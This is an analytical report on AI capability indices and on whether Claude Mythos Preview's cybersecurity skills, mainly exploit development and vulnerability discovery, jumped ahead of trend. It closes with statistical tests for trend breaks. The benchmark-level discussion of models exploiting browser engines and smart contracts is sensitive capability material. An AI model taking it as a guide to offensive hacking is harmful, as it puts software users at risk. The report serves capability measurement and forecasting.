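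Epoch AI's second component gives positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and research-level mathematics. The five models with the highest values are all Claude models, and those with the lowest include GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". It was only slightly larger than chance would produce, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding and agentic work.

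Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reached a similar result by comparing Claude models' general ECI with their software engineering and mathematics indices. It included only models with at least two benchmarks in each field. Most generations of Claude were ahead of their general level in software engineering, and recent ones still are. The shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics indices of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general ECI, or about a month of progress. If it has closed, Claudiness was partly a result of Anthropic's priorities, which can change from one release to the next.

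Scores on a test of an unusual skill can follow the general pattern much less closely. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of neuropsychological tests, including visual puzzles that require completing a grid of shapes. Scores on the visual puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, compared with 0.86 for the whole set of tests. With ten models, the 95% interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result is only a reason to test more models.

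### Predicting hidden scores

A more demanding check is to fit several abilities and see whether they predict scores that the fit has not used. If $\theta_{mk}$ is the ability of model $m$ in skill $k$, and $a_{bk}$ is how much benchmark $b$ depends on that skill, the expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\Big)$$

where $d_b$ sets the difficulty. With one skill this is the ECI equation in different notation. The comparison then takes four steps:

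1. Hide a tenth of the scores at random.
2. Fit one version with a single ability and another with several to the remaining scores.
3. Predict the hidden scores with both versions and compare the errors.
4. Repeat with other hidden scores, and keep the extra abilities only if they reduce the error consistently.

The result depends on which scores are hidden. Suppose the model in the earlier example scores 80% on three cybersecurity benchmarks where its ECI predicts 62%. If the hidden tenth includes only one of these scores, the version with a separate cybersecurity ability can use the other two to predict something closer to 80%. If all three are hidden, it has no evidence of the model's strength in cybersecurity and also predicts about 62%. Adding abilities can therefore help describe a jump that benchmarks have already measured, but not predict one before the model is tested in that domain.

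*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six structures on individual answers from more than 4,000 open models to six benchmarks. The table shows each structure's error in reproducing the correlations between questions (RMSEA, where lower is better) and its accuracy in predicting held-out answers (AUC). AUC is the chance that the fitted structure gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

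| Structure | RMSEA | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| General factor acting through six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General factor plus six independent factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General factor plus six correlated factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

A general factor plus independent benchmark factors did best overall, so one number described these models fairly well but incompletely. The most flexible structure fit the known scores best, with the lowest RMSEA, but had one of the worst results on held-out answers, so a better fit alone does not justify adding more abilities. The extra factors correspond to benchmarks rather than skills, and some may reflect question format.

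Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed 1,000 open models' answers to MMLU's 14,042 questions and found two abilities, one for science and mathematics subjects and another for everything else. The two had a correlation of 0.965, but together they predicted held-out answers better than a single ability did. Someone who chose the top 50 models by overall score would miss about 11 of the top 50 for science and mathematics.

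*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,272 open models across 56 MMLU subjects. The correlations between subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. But 98% of the models were community variants, most of them based on a few original models. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models likewise covered only 50 combinations of model family and size. Because so many of the models are closely related, neither sample can show how abilities vary across independently trained frontier models.

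A 2026 version of the ECI scores frontier models and human test-takers on four abilities, which correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did. Including humans probably accounts for part of this advantage, because people easily solve some puzzles that models fail and struggle with science questions that models answer well. Only 6% of the table of scores was filled, and the fit needed added assumptions, such as that newer models in a family tend to be better, to settle on one set of abilities. None of the four abilities is specific to cybersecurity.

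### Why a high correlation leaves room for a jump

Suppose a model's ability in one field equals its general ability plus a part specific to that field. General ability rises by 15 points a year, and the specific part varies independently between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, or four months of progress. For models released evenly over three years, general ability has a standard deviation of 13 points, so its correlation with ability in the field is

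$$\frac{13}{\sqrt{13^2 + 5^2}} \approx 0.93$$

About one model in 25 would still be at least seven months ahead of its general level in that field. Among models from a single season, whose general ability might vary by only 3 points, the correlation would be 0.51. The high correlation mostly reflects the gap between old and new models, but buyers and regulators usually have to compare new ones.

A jump may not even lower the correlation. If 40 models follow this pattern and a new one is added at the top of the general range with a seven-month lead in the field, the correlation rises slightly, from 0.933 to 0.937. This is because the new model is far above average on both measures, which outweighs its distance from the line. Someone checking only the correlation would therefore miss the jump, but the new model's residual would show it.

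These figures also depend on developers continuing to train models as before, because a correlation reflects the mix of data and methods used so far. If a company starts training a model intensively on exploit development, the domain-specific part of its performance can grow well beyond its old range, by an amount that data from earlier models could not have predicted.

### Do large gains stay broad?

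Most large recorded gains have been broad, which defenders of a single number can cite in its favour. When Google released Gemini 3, it claimed the best results on 19 diverse benchmarks. Krakauer's general factor rose faster from about mid-2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, with gains in mathematics, science and programming. Based on this record, a forecaster should expect the next large gain to be broad too. But the record over-represents broad gains, because a jump in a field with few benchmarks would barely have shown up in it.

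Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and models improve across the board because customers want them to and developers pay for it. Epoch counts Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training may be stronger evidence, although such training could carry over to other tasks.

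Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual skill that their training did not cover and checking whether the scores follow general capability. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what the training covered. Developers could run a cleaner experiment by giving two copies of the same base model equal amounts of further training, one in cybersecurity and one in unrelated subjects, and then testing both in every field. It would favour the deep world if both copies improved about equally at cybersecurity, and the contingent world if the cybersecurity training improved only that skill.

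Outsiders can collect slower but useful evidence by predicting each new model's scores in one field from its scores in others, using curves fitted before its release. After a few dozen releases, they would know how often a model leads by six months or more in only one field. They would need several unsaturated tests in every field of interest.

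## Building a separate index for one domain: cybersecurity and Claude Mythos Preview

Many public tests measure hacking skill, but hardly any count towards the general ECI. Epoch AI therefore built the Cyber ECI, which uses the same curve but rates models only on cybersecurity tests. In June 2026 it put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. A month earlier, a blogger working from public results had put the lead at less than one month. The two estimates used different tests, partly different versions of the model and different ways of combining the results.

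### Refitting ability on one field's tests

For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI starts from the finished general index:

1. Take each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and hold them fixed.
2. Drop every score from outside the field. A model needs at least two scores inside it.
3. For each model, find the capability that brings the predicted scores closest to the remaining ones, using least squares and the same weak penalty as the older general fit.
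4. Put the results on the same scale as the general ECI.

Suppose a model has taken three tests in a field, each with a slope of 0.1.

| Difficulty of the test | Model's score | Capability this score implies |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 73% | 150 |
| 150 | 62% | 155 |
| 160 | 50% | 160 |

The best fit is about 156. If the model's general ECI is 150, it performs in this field like a typical model six points higher, which is about five months of progress at 15 points a year.

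To compute the error bars, Epoch uses about 1,000 plausible sets of difficulties and slopes from the general fit. For each set, it draws ten random samples from the model's scores, in which some scores can appear twice and others not at all, and refits the capability to each sample. The error bars cover the middle 90% of the 10,000 results. In the example, a sample that includes the easiest test twice and omits the hardest gives a capability of about 152. Resampling alone produces an interval from 152 to 159, which is five months wide.

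These intervals are unreliable for models with very few scores. With two scores, a quarter of the samples contain only the first and a quarter only the second, so the interval runs from one implied capability to the other. If both scores imply a capability of 155, resampling adds no width, even though two tests provide little evidence.

### Why cybersecurity needed a joint refit

Epoch could not take the first step for most cybersecurity tests, because a benchmark outside the general pool has no difficulty or slope to hold fixed. It therefore added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, refitted the whole index by least squares, and then followed the usual steps. If some models score 40% on a new hacking test, for example, the general benchmarks in this joint fit show how capable those models are. The joint fit supplies only 200 sets of benchmark values, so the cyber intervals come from 2,000 refits.

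Epoch AI describes fifteen tests in its June analysis. It probably reached its total of 34 by separately counting AISI's four difficulty tiers and two ranges, two versions of an OpenAI capture-the-flag test, and OpenAI's 15 internal ranges. If so, OpenAI's ranges make up almost half of the entries, and their scores come from OpenAI's own reports. The Cyber ECI values of an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model can then depend on rather different tests.

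The tests also define success differently. Most score single attempts, but OpenAI's ranges count a success if any of 16 attempts works. This is fine as long as every model on a test gets the same number of attempts, because a more generous rule only makes the test look easier in the fit.

The joint fit also ties the slopes of the cyber tests to the general pace of progress, as in Epoch's other domain indices. The Cyber ECI can therefore show a single jump in cyber capability, but not how fast that capability is improving over the years.

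### The June 2026 estimate

Epoch compared each model with a straight line through cyber results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both intervals exclude zero, so by Epoch's method both models were ahead of the trend. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Mythos Preview, so the difference in ability between them was about three and a half months of progress.

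The estimate for Mythos Preview depends heavily on which version was tested. Anthropic gave some outside testers an early snapshot. On 7 April it released a considerably stronger version to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing widely used software. Epoch plots the two separately, and the early one was very close to GPT-5.5. AISI also got better results with a newer checkpoint, which finished one of AISI's cyber ranges in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what frontier AI can do.

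The lead also depends on the date used for the model. Epoch counts from April, when only selected partners had access, whereas most other models are dated by their public release. A date in June would reduce the lead from seven months to five. The date could also be earlier, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that an early version was in internal use from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

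Much of the lead comes from four sources:

- ExploitBench has 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. Models climb a ladder of 16 capabilities that ends with running any code they like, and the standard protections stay on.
- ExploitGym, with its 898 vulnerabilities, switches those protections off. Some of its tasks also involve V8, so the two tests overlap in subject.
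- AISI's cyber ranges test whole attacks on a small simulated network.
- SCONE-Bench, made by Anthropic, has 405 smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Epoch gave Mythos Preview 100% on the strength of Anthropic's remark that it had exploited every vulnerability tested.

SCONE-Bench is the weakest of these, since the developer made the test and reported the score. The resampling allows for a single misleading test. If a model has ten cyber scores, about a third of the samples leave out any given one, but fewer than 1 in 100 leave out all four. If Epoch calculated the June interval this way, the interval barely accounts for the possibility that all four overstate the model's ability for a shared reason, such as training on similar tasks.

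CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, offers a rough check because it is not among the four. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.8, released seven weeks later, completed 16.6%. With a slope of 0.1, that gap is about seven index points, or six months of progress. Opus 4.8 may not have been the best cyber model of its time, so the result is better evidence of a large difference between the two models than of a lead of any particular size over the trend.

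### The sceptics' case

Point Estimate's blog post *How good is Mythos?* makes the most careful argument against a large jump. It fitted a trend to the best earlier scores on each cyber test and estimated how many months ahead of that trend Mythos Preview was. The median across tests was 0.75 months, and the 90th percentile of the simulations was only 2.6 months. GPT-5.5 was slightly further ahead, at 1.36 months.

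The individual results looked unremarkable too. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly on the predicted trend, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Mythos Preview was also on trend on CTI-REALM, Microsoft's cybersecurity benchmark. It was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step range, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in its best attempt. GPT-5.5 cost about a quarter or a fifth as much per token, so Point Estimate expected it to do better than Mythos Preview for the same money.

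*Against Credulous AI Hype* argues that readers should treat the documents developers publish with a new model as advertising. This warning is fair for SCONE-Bench and the other scores Anthropic reported itself. It applies less to the findings of AISI, a government body with its own tests. AISI counts the jumps in cyber capability shown by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest since it began testing.

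In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited a chart by Ramez Naam to point out that Mythos Preview was not far off trend on the general ECI. He was replying to alarm over METR's time horizons, not to claims about hacking. His reading can be correct even if the model had a seven-month lead in cybersecurity, because a lead confined to that domain would move the general index by only about five days.

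### Why the estimates differ

The early version accounts for part of the disagreement. Both the Microsoft result and the AISI results available when Point Estimate wrote came from it. CTI-REALM also measures a different skill, because models read threat reports and write rules for detecting attacks. It is the only explicitly defensive test in Epoch's collection, and an average result on it is weak evidence about a model's ability to develop exploits.

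But the near-tie on CyberGym needs another explanation, because Anthropic ran that test on the final version. The most likely one is saturation. Epoch caps the score at 95% but thinks the true limit is lower, because the instructions don't make it clear enough that models must use the vulnerability described. Anthropic reported that frontier models crash the program more than 95% of the time if any vulnerability counts, so some recorded failures are crashes that used a different vulnerability.

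The next table shows how much the cap matters. It rescales the two scores and converts the gap into months, assuming a slope of 0.1 and 15 points a year. The 85% cap is only an illustration.

| Assumed maximum | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.1% | 81.8% | 0.7 months |
| 95% | 87.5% | 86.1% | 1 month |
| 85% | 97.8% | 96.2% | 4.3 months |

The same gap of 1.3 percentage points can thus mean a tie or a lead of several months. It is also about as large as the random error expected with 1,507 tasks. Point Estimate called CyberGym the strongest evidence against a large jump, because the other tests had too little data to rule out a lead of several months. But if Epoch is right about the cap, the CyberGym result is weak evidence for or against a large jump.

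AISI's shorter tasks could also no longer measure how far apart Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the same problem with older tests in general, many of which use staged challenges or bugs that developers have already fixed.

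Taking the median adds to the effect. Suppose a model is ten months ahead on four tests that can measure its lead, and on trend on six others that are saturated or test something else. The median lead is zero and the average is four months. A median protects against a single outlier, but it also misses a real jump that fewer than half of the tests can detect. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two of the tests used in Epoch's estimate, became available only after the first comparisons of the two models.

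Point Estimate's reading was therefore reasonable in May, but later results make a lead of less than a month unlikely. The sceptics were right that the early version was about level with GPT-5.5, and their point about cost still holds. Epoch's interval also includes a lead of only three months.

### Exploit development

The evidence for a jump is strongest in exploit development, which most of Epoch's tests measure. Anthropic also ran a test on Firefox 147. It had worked with Mozilla, the browser's maker, to find several vulnerabilities in that version, and Opus 4.6 had exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. For the test, Anthropic sorted crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 categories. It gave each model five attempts per category to turn the crashes into an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. A controlled crash earned half a point, and full code execution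 earned one point.

Mythos Preview did far better than its predecessors across the 250 attempts, but almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whatever crash it started from. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still outperformed the earlier models. In all, it used four different bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox and several other defences, so a successful run was not a complete attack on a real user. The results are evidence of the same skill that ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure, on different software, but they come from the model's own developer.

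### Vulnerability discovery

Vulnerability discovery has no unsaturated public benchmark. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's private test based on OSS-Fuzz, in which models find a weakness and then try to exploit it. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8. Its odds of success were about twice as high, but the score combines skill at finding weaknesses with skill at exploiting them.

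Many people have looked instead at CVEs, the entries in a public register of software vulnerabilities. Epoch AI counted CVEs of high or critical severity from 21 large organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. It later reported about 1,550 for June and 2,500 for July. The monthly record before Mythos Preview was about 490, or 440 before revisions to the register.

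The pattern is less clear when every reporting organisation is included. The table compares the total number of high and critical entries in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* with the 2025 average of about 1,634 a month.

| Month in 2026 | High and critical CVEs | Compared with 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| February | 1,905 | +17% |
| March | 2,926 | +79% |
| April | 2,561 | +57% |
| May | 3,247 | +99% |
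| June | 4,125 | +152% |
| July | 5,422 | +232% |
| October | 8,491 | +420% |

The count was higher in March than in April, the month of the announcement. Poleg's *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* also finds that the rise was under way by February. This doesn't rule out an effect from the model, since Anthropic used it to find bugs before announcing it. But the register records when a vulnerability became public, not when someone found it or with what tool, so the dates can't show whether the model contributed to the rise.

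Spending is a more serious problem. If the number of vulnerabilities found per dollar stayed the same, spending 3.6 times as much on searching would produce the 262% rise without a better model. Anthropic offered Glasswing partners up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI started a similar programme in May. But easy bugs run out, so finding as many per dollar at a much higher level of spending might require a better model. Separating the effect of spending from that of better models would require knowing what the organisations spent before and after.

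The findings are mostly real. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, independent firms or Anthropic reviewed 1,752 findings rated high or critical and confirmed 1,587, about 91%. This doesn't show that an older model would have missed the same bugs. Critics cited in TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* attribute the results to massive computing power and good workflows. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic presented, but recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large codebase.

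Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a widely used library for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the AI tools the project had used before. Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at discovery. The result may reflect curl more than the models, since curl's code is among the most heavily audited in the world. If few bugs are left, even a much better model will find few, just as two strong models will get similar scores on a saturated benchmark.

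Glasswing partners were more enthusiastic. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, though it found no new classes of bug. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, a claim that also covers OpenAI's models. These partners received free credits, so they are not neutral. Epoch concludes that the gain in discovery probably consists mostly of fewer false alarms and better judgment of which bugs are serious. Even that could matter a good deal, because people have to check what the model reports.

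### What the general index showed

Epoch AI appears never to have published a general ECI value for Mythos Preview, although Anthropic says Epoch tested the model before its release. Epoch's table from September 2026 has no value for it, but does include GLM-5.1, released the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Muse Spark, released a day later. Claims that the ECI "showed" Mythos Preview to be on trend therefore rely on other people's estimates.

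Point Estimate made three estimates of Mythos Preview's score on Epoch's index. The first used scores that Anthropic had published on tests in the index and gave 160.35, about one month ahead of trend. The second replaced one faulty coding test with the harder SWE-bench Pro, added a few other tests, and gave 161.5, or two months ahead. The third converted Anthropic's own index to Epoch's scale and gave 161. The first and third estimates were compatible with no lead over the trend, and the second depended heavily on SWE-bench Pro, where Mythos Preview may have memorised some solutions. Todd also cites about 161 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, but had heard that this was probably slightly too high because of an error in how Anthropic set its scale.

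GPT-5.5 Pro, released about two weeks later, has a general ECI of 161.7. On these estimates, the general index would have put Mythos Preview about level with GPT-5.5 Pro and would not have shown a seven-month lead in exploit development. That fits the dilution calculated earlier. But Mythos Preview is an imperfect example of a general index missing a jump, because this is a reconstruction of what the index would have shown.

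Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, the AECI, did show an unusually fast gain. It draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, and this one took two. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics counts for more at the top of Epoch's index. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, and it had few tests hard enough to score the model precisely. The AECI also compares Mythos Preview only with earlier Claude models, so some of the gain may be Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

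### Later models on the Cyber ECI

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) updated the Cyber ECI in July. It describes both the Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as very large leaps over the earlier trend, but shows the leaps only in a chart and doesn't give their size in months. Because a second developer's model is also far above that trend, the April result looks less like a quirk of one company's training or of the particular tests its model took.

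For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the best evidence is a single test on which scores were not yet close to the maximum. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which uses real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. The odds of success rose by a factor of about 3.5. If FrontierCyber had a slope of 0.1, that increase would equal about 12 index points, or ten months of progress at the usual pace. With a slope of 0.2, it would equal five months. A reliable figure would require results from enough models to estimate the test's slope.

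## Testing for a break in the trend

A model may score above the trend line because of a real jump in capability or because of luck. Telling the two apart requires a rule for how large a deviation from the trend counts as a jump, and an estimate of how often that rule gives a false alarm. One rule compares the pace of progress before and after a suspected break, which works best on a general index with many models. For a single field with few results, it is more practical to add up the deviations of successive models.

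### Comparing the pace before and after

The first test fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint $T$. If $y$ is the index value and $t$ the release date, then

$$y(t) = \begin{cases} a + b_1 t & \text{if } t \le T \\ a + b_1 T + b_2\,(t - T) & \text{if } t > T \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{b_2}{b_1}$$

$b_1$ is the pace before the break, $b_2$ the pace after it, and $R$ the slope ratio. A ratio of 1 means the pace stayed the same, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled. The equation has no term for a one-time rise in level, so such a rise also shows up as a faster pace.

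Ho and colleagues apply this test mainly to frontier models, meaning those that set a new record when they came out. They estimate the breakpoint and the two slopes from the data, and count an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes passes a threshold.

On real data, their fit put the break in April 2024. The pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to 16.5 points a year on the public ECI scale. The ratio of 1.95 is just under their chosen threshold of 2, so by their rule they had not detected an acceleration. When they included the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7. They also point to METR's time horizons, which may have begun doubling every four months in 2024 instead of every seven, a ratio of 1.75. The three estimates share many models, but together they make it likely that progress sped up that year, by somewhat less than a factor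 of two.

The date of the break is less certain. The most obvious cause is reasoning models, but the first of these appeared in September 2024, after the estimated break. If they raised the index suddenly, fitting two connected lines to the data might date the break a few months too early.

### How often the test is wrong

Ho and colleagues also tried the method on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had accelerated. A typical simulation had 30 benchmarks of rising difficulty and 600 models spread over ten years. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores between 5% and 95%. Capability rose by about 0.55 units a year until a chosen date and faster after that.

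When noise was moderate and every model accelerated, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on this delay. Raising it from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

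But the method also gave many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose an index maker tests 1,000 periods, progress accelerates in 100 of them, and the test catches 90 of those. At the average rate, it also gives 342 false alarms in the other 900 periods, so only about one alarm in five is real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. They call their method ad hoc and suggest that sequential testing, which is designed for data that arrive one at a time, might do better.

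The second line can be very short, which is probably part of the problem. Suppose the trend rises by 15 points a year and each index value has a random error of 2 points. The slope between two models released two months apart then has a standard error of 17 points a year, which is more than the trend. Random error alone would produce a ratio above 2 about one time in five. If the models are six months apart, the standard error is under 6 points a year, and the chance drops below 1%.

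The simulated delay of two to three months also depends on a steady supply of 60 models a year, or 10 to 15 new releases in that period. A single company, or a field in which few models have taken the hard tests, may have only one or two. Anyone who uses the slope ratio should simulate their own number of models and noise level without an acceleration, then choose a threshold that the ratio exceeds in only 5% of those simulations.

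### The bend at Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic used the slope ratio to check whether Mythos Preview departed from the trend of earlier Claude models on the company's own index, the AECI. Anthropic fitted the index using about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data. The trend line included only Claude models that had set a new company record, each at its best setting.

Anthropic tried each of the three preceding frontier models as the breakpoint instead of estimating it. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the system card, lists the result for each breakpoint.

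A one-time rise in level can produce almost the same spread. If a model is $J$ months ahead of an unchanged trend and $\tau$ months have passed since the breakpoint, the line between them has a slope ratio of

$$R = 1 + \frac{J}{\tau}$$

The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days later, put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line rising 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months. The table compares the ratios this lead would produce with the ones Anthropic found.

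| Breakpoint | Months before Mythos Preview | Ratio expected from a five-month rise in level | Anthropic's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3 | 1.8 | about 2 |

The highest ratio mostly reflects the short time between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so it does not mean that progress had become four times as fast. Anthropic warned that it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue.

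To check the result, the company recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. It also tried removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. It found the ratio relatively stable, although the error bars for Mythos Preview were large.

Those error bars may also be too narrow. Two random selections of 80% of the same benchmarks overlap heavily, so they differ less than two independently chosen collections would. For a statistic that behaves like an average, the spread across such selections is half the true sampling error, so the error bars should be about twice as wide unless Anthropic already corrects for this. The system card does not mention a correction.

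A further check, called a walk-forward analysis, recalculates the index at each past release date using only the data available at the time. This shows whether models that now fit the trend looked like breaks when they came out. If half of all earlier models had looked like breaks on release, another apparent break would be weak evidence that the trend had changed. Anthropic describes the check but does not report how many earlier models looked like breaks, which would have helped estimate the false alarm rate.

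None of these checks can settle what Anthropic calls its greatest uncertainty, the choice of benchmarks, because they all draw on the same collection.

Even so, the AECI is an important counterexample to the claim that general indices miss jumps. Dilution would probably have reduced a gain in hacking alone to a fraction of a point, so a lead of almost six points suggests that the model had also improved in other fields, such as coding. But the bend could not show that cybersecurity was among the fields that improved most.

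### Did AI assistance cause the bend?

Anthropic wanted to know the cause because its safety policy has a threshold for AI systems that greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic gives four reasons for not attributing a doubling of the pace to AI assistance:

- Staff who worked on the advances said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time.
- The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it. Any AI contribution would have come from earlier models, and the effect of Mythos Preview on later ones was still unknown.
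- Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive (the geometric mean of their answers), but research also needs computing power to test ideas. Anthropic calculated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.
- Staff had reported several major research contributions by the model in its first weeks of use. On closer inspection, these turned out to be smaller than they had seemed or to have followed an approach that a human had specified.

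The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic says they are the hardest to substantiate in public because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information. Under the second reason, AI assistance could still have contributed to the bend, but the bend would then be evidence more about earlier models than about Mythos Preview.

The third reason depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' productivity. If multiplying productivity by $u$ multiplies the pace of progress by $u^{\varepsilon}$, then $\varepsilon$ measures that response. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the reported fourfold productivity gain, or a factor of about 40. This implies an $\varepsilon$ of 0.19, at which a fourfold gain would multiply the pace by only 1.3. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.4, the same gain would multiply it by 1.7, and a productivity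 gain of less than sixfold would be enough to double it. The conclusion is therefore sensitive to $\varepsilon$, which nobody knows well. METR, in comments that Anthropic published in September, suspects that staff may have overestimated their gains, which would make a doubling less likely.

### The AECI after April

The next models fit a one-time rise better than a lasting change in pace. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were on the old trend, while Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were above it. It did not see a further change in slope, but called the evidence inconclusive. The September system card for Mythos 5.1 added another model and new estimates for two earlier ones.

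| System card | Model | AECI | 95% interval | Benchmarks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 67 |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 40 |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 97 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 64 |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 |

As with any refitted index, only values from the same system card are comparable. In the September card, Mythos 5.1 is 1.25 points better than Opus 5, but comparing its September value with Opus 5's July value would make the newer model look slightly worse.

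The index rose by 2.5 points in the about twelve weeks between Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. That is 11 points a year, no faster than before Mythos Preview. Anthropic concludes that the April jump shifted the trend line upward once but did not permanently speed up progress.

This is the most plausible reading of the data so far, but the evidence against a faster pace is weak. The interval for Mythos 5.1 is almost 11 points wide, equivalent to more than nine months of progress on the old trend. Errors that the models share matter less when comparing the models, but twelve weeks is a short time to measure a pace.

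Deciding which models belong to the frontier also takes some judgment. In July, Opus 5 had the highest value Anthropic had ever measured, but the company left it out of the slope ratio because its lead over Mythos 5 was too small to be statistically meaningful. In September, Anthropic called Opus 5 its previous frontier. The second line has so few models that adding or omitting one can noticeably change the ratio.

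Tracking the ratio over time could help distinguish a rise in level from a faster pace. If the level rose, and the breakpoint stays at Opus 4.6 and the lead at five months, the formula implies that the ratio should fall from 3.5 in April to about 1.7 in September and 1.4 by February 2027. If the pace has doubled, the ratio should settle near 2.

### A running alarm for one field

A cumulative sum makes better use of a few results in a single field than a slope ratio does. It keeps a running total of how far each new result lies above expectation, so either one large excess or a series of small ones can trigger an alarm. Factory inspectors use this method to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment.

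1. Fit a trend to the field's results up to a fixed date, and do not refit it when new models arrive.
2. For each new model, subtract the value that the trend predicts for its release date.
3. Divide this residual by the typical size of such a miss. The result is the standardised residual $z$.
4. Start with $S = 0$ and update it after each model:

$$S_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{old}} + z - 0.5)$$

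5. Raise an alarm when $S$ exceeds 4.

The typical miss in step 3 has to include uncertainty about the trend line. If $s$ is the scatter of $n$ earlier models around the line, $t_i$ their release dates and $\bar t$ the average date, then the typical miss for a new model is

$$s_{\text{pred}} = s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t_{\text{new}} - \bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

If a trend is fitted to ten earlier models released at monthly intervals, with a scatter of 2 points around it, the standard error of the prediction for a model released a month later is 2.4 points. A model 6 points above the trend therefore has a $z$ of 2.5, rather than the 3 given by dividing by the scatter alone.

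The next table works through four invented models.

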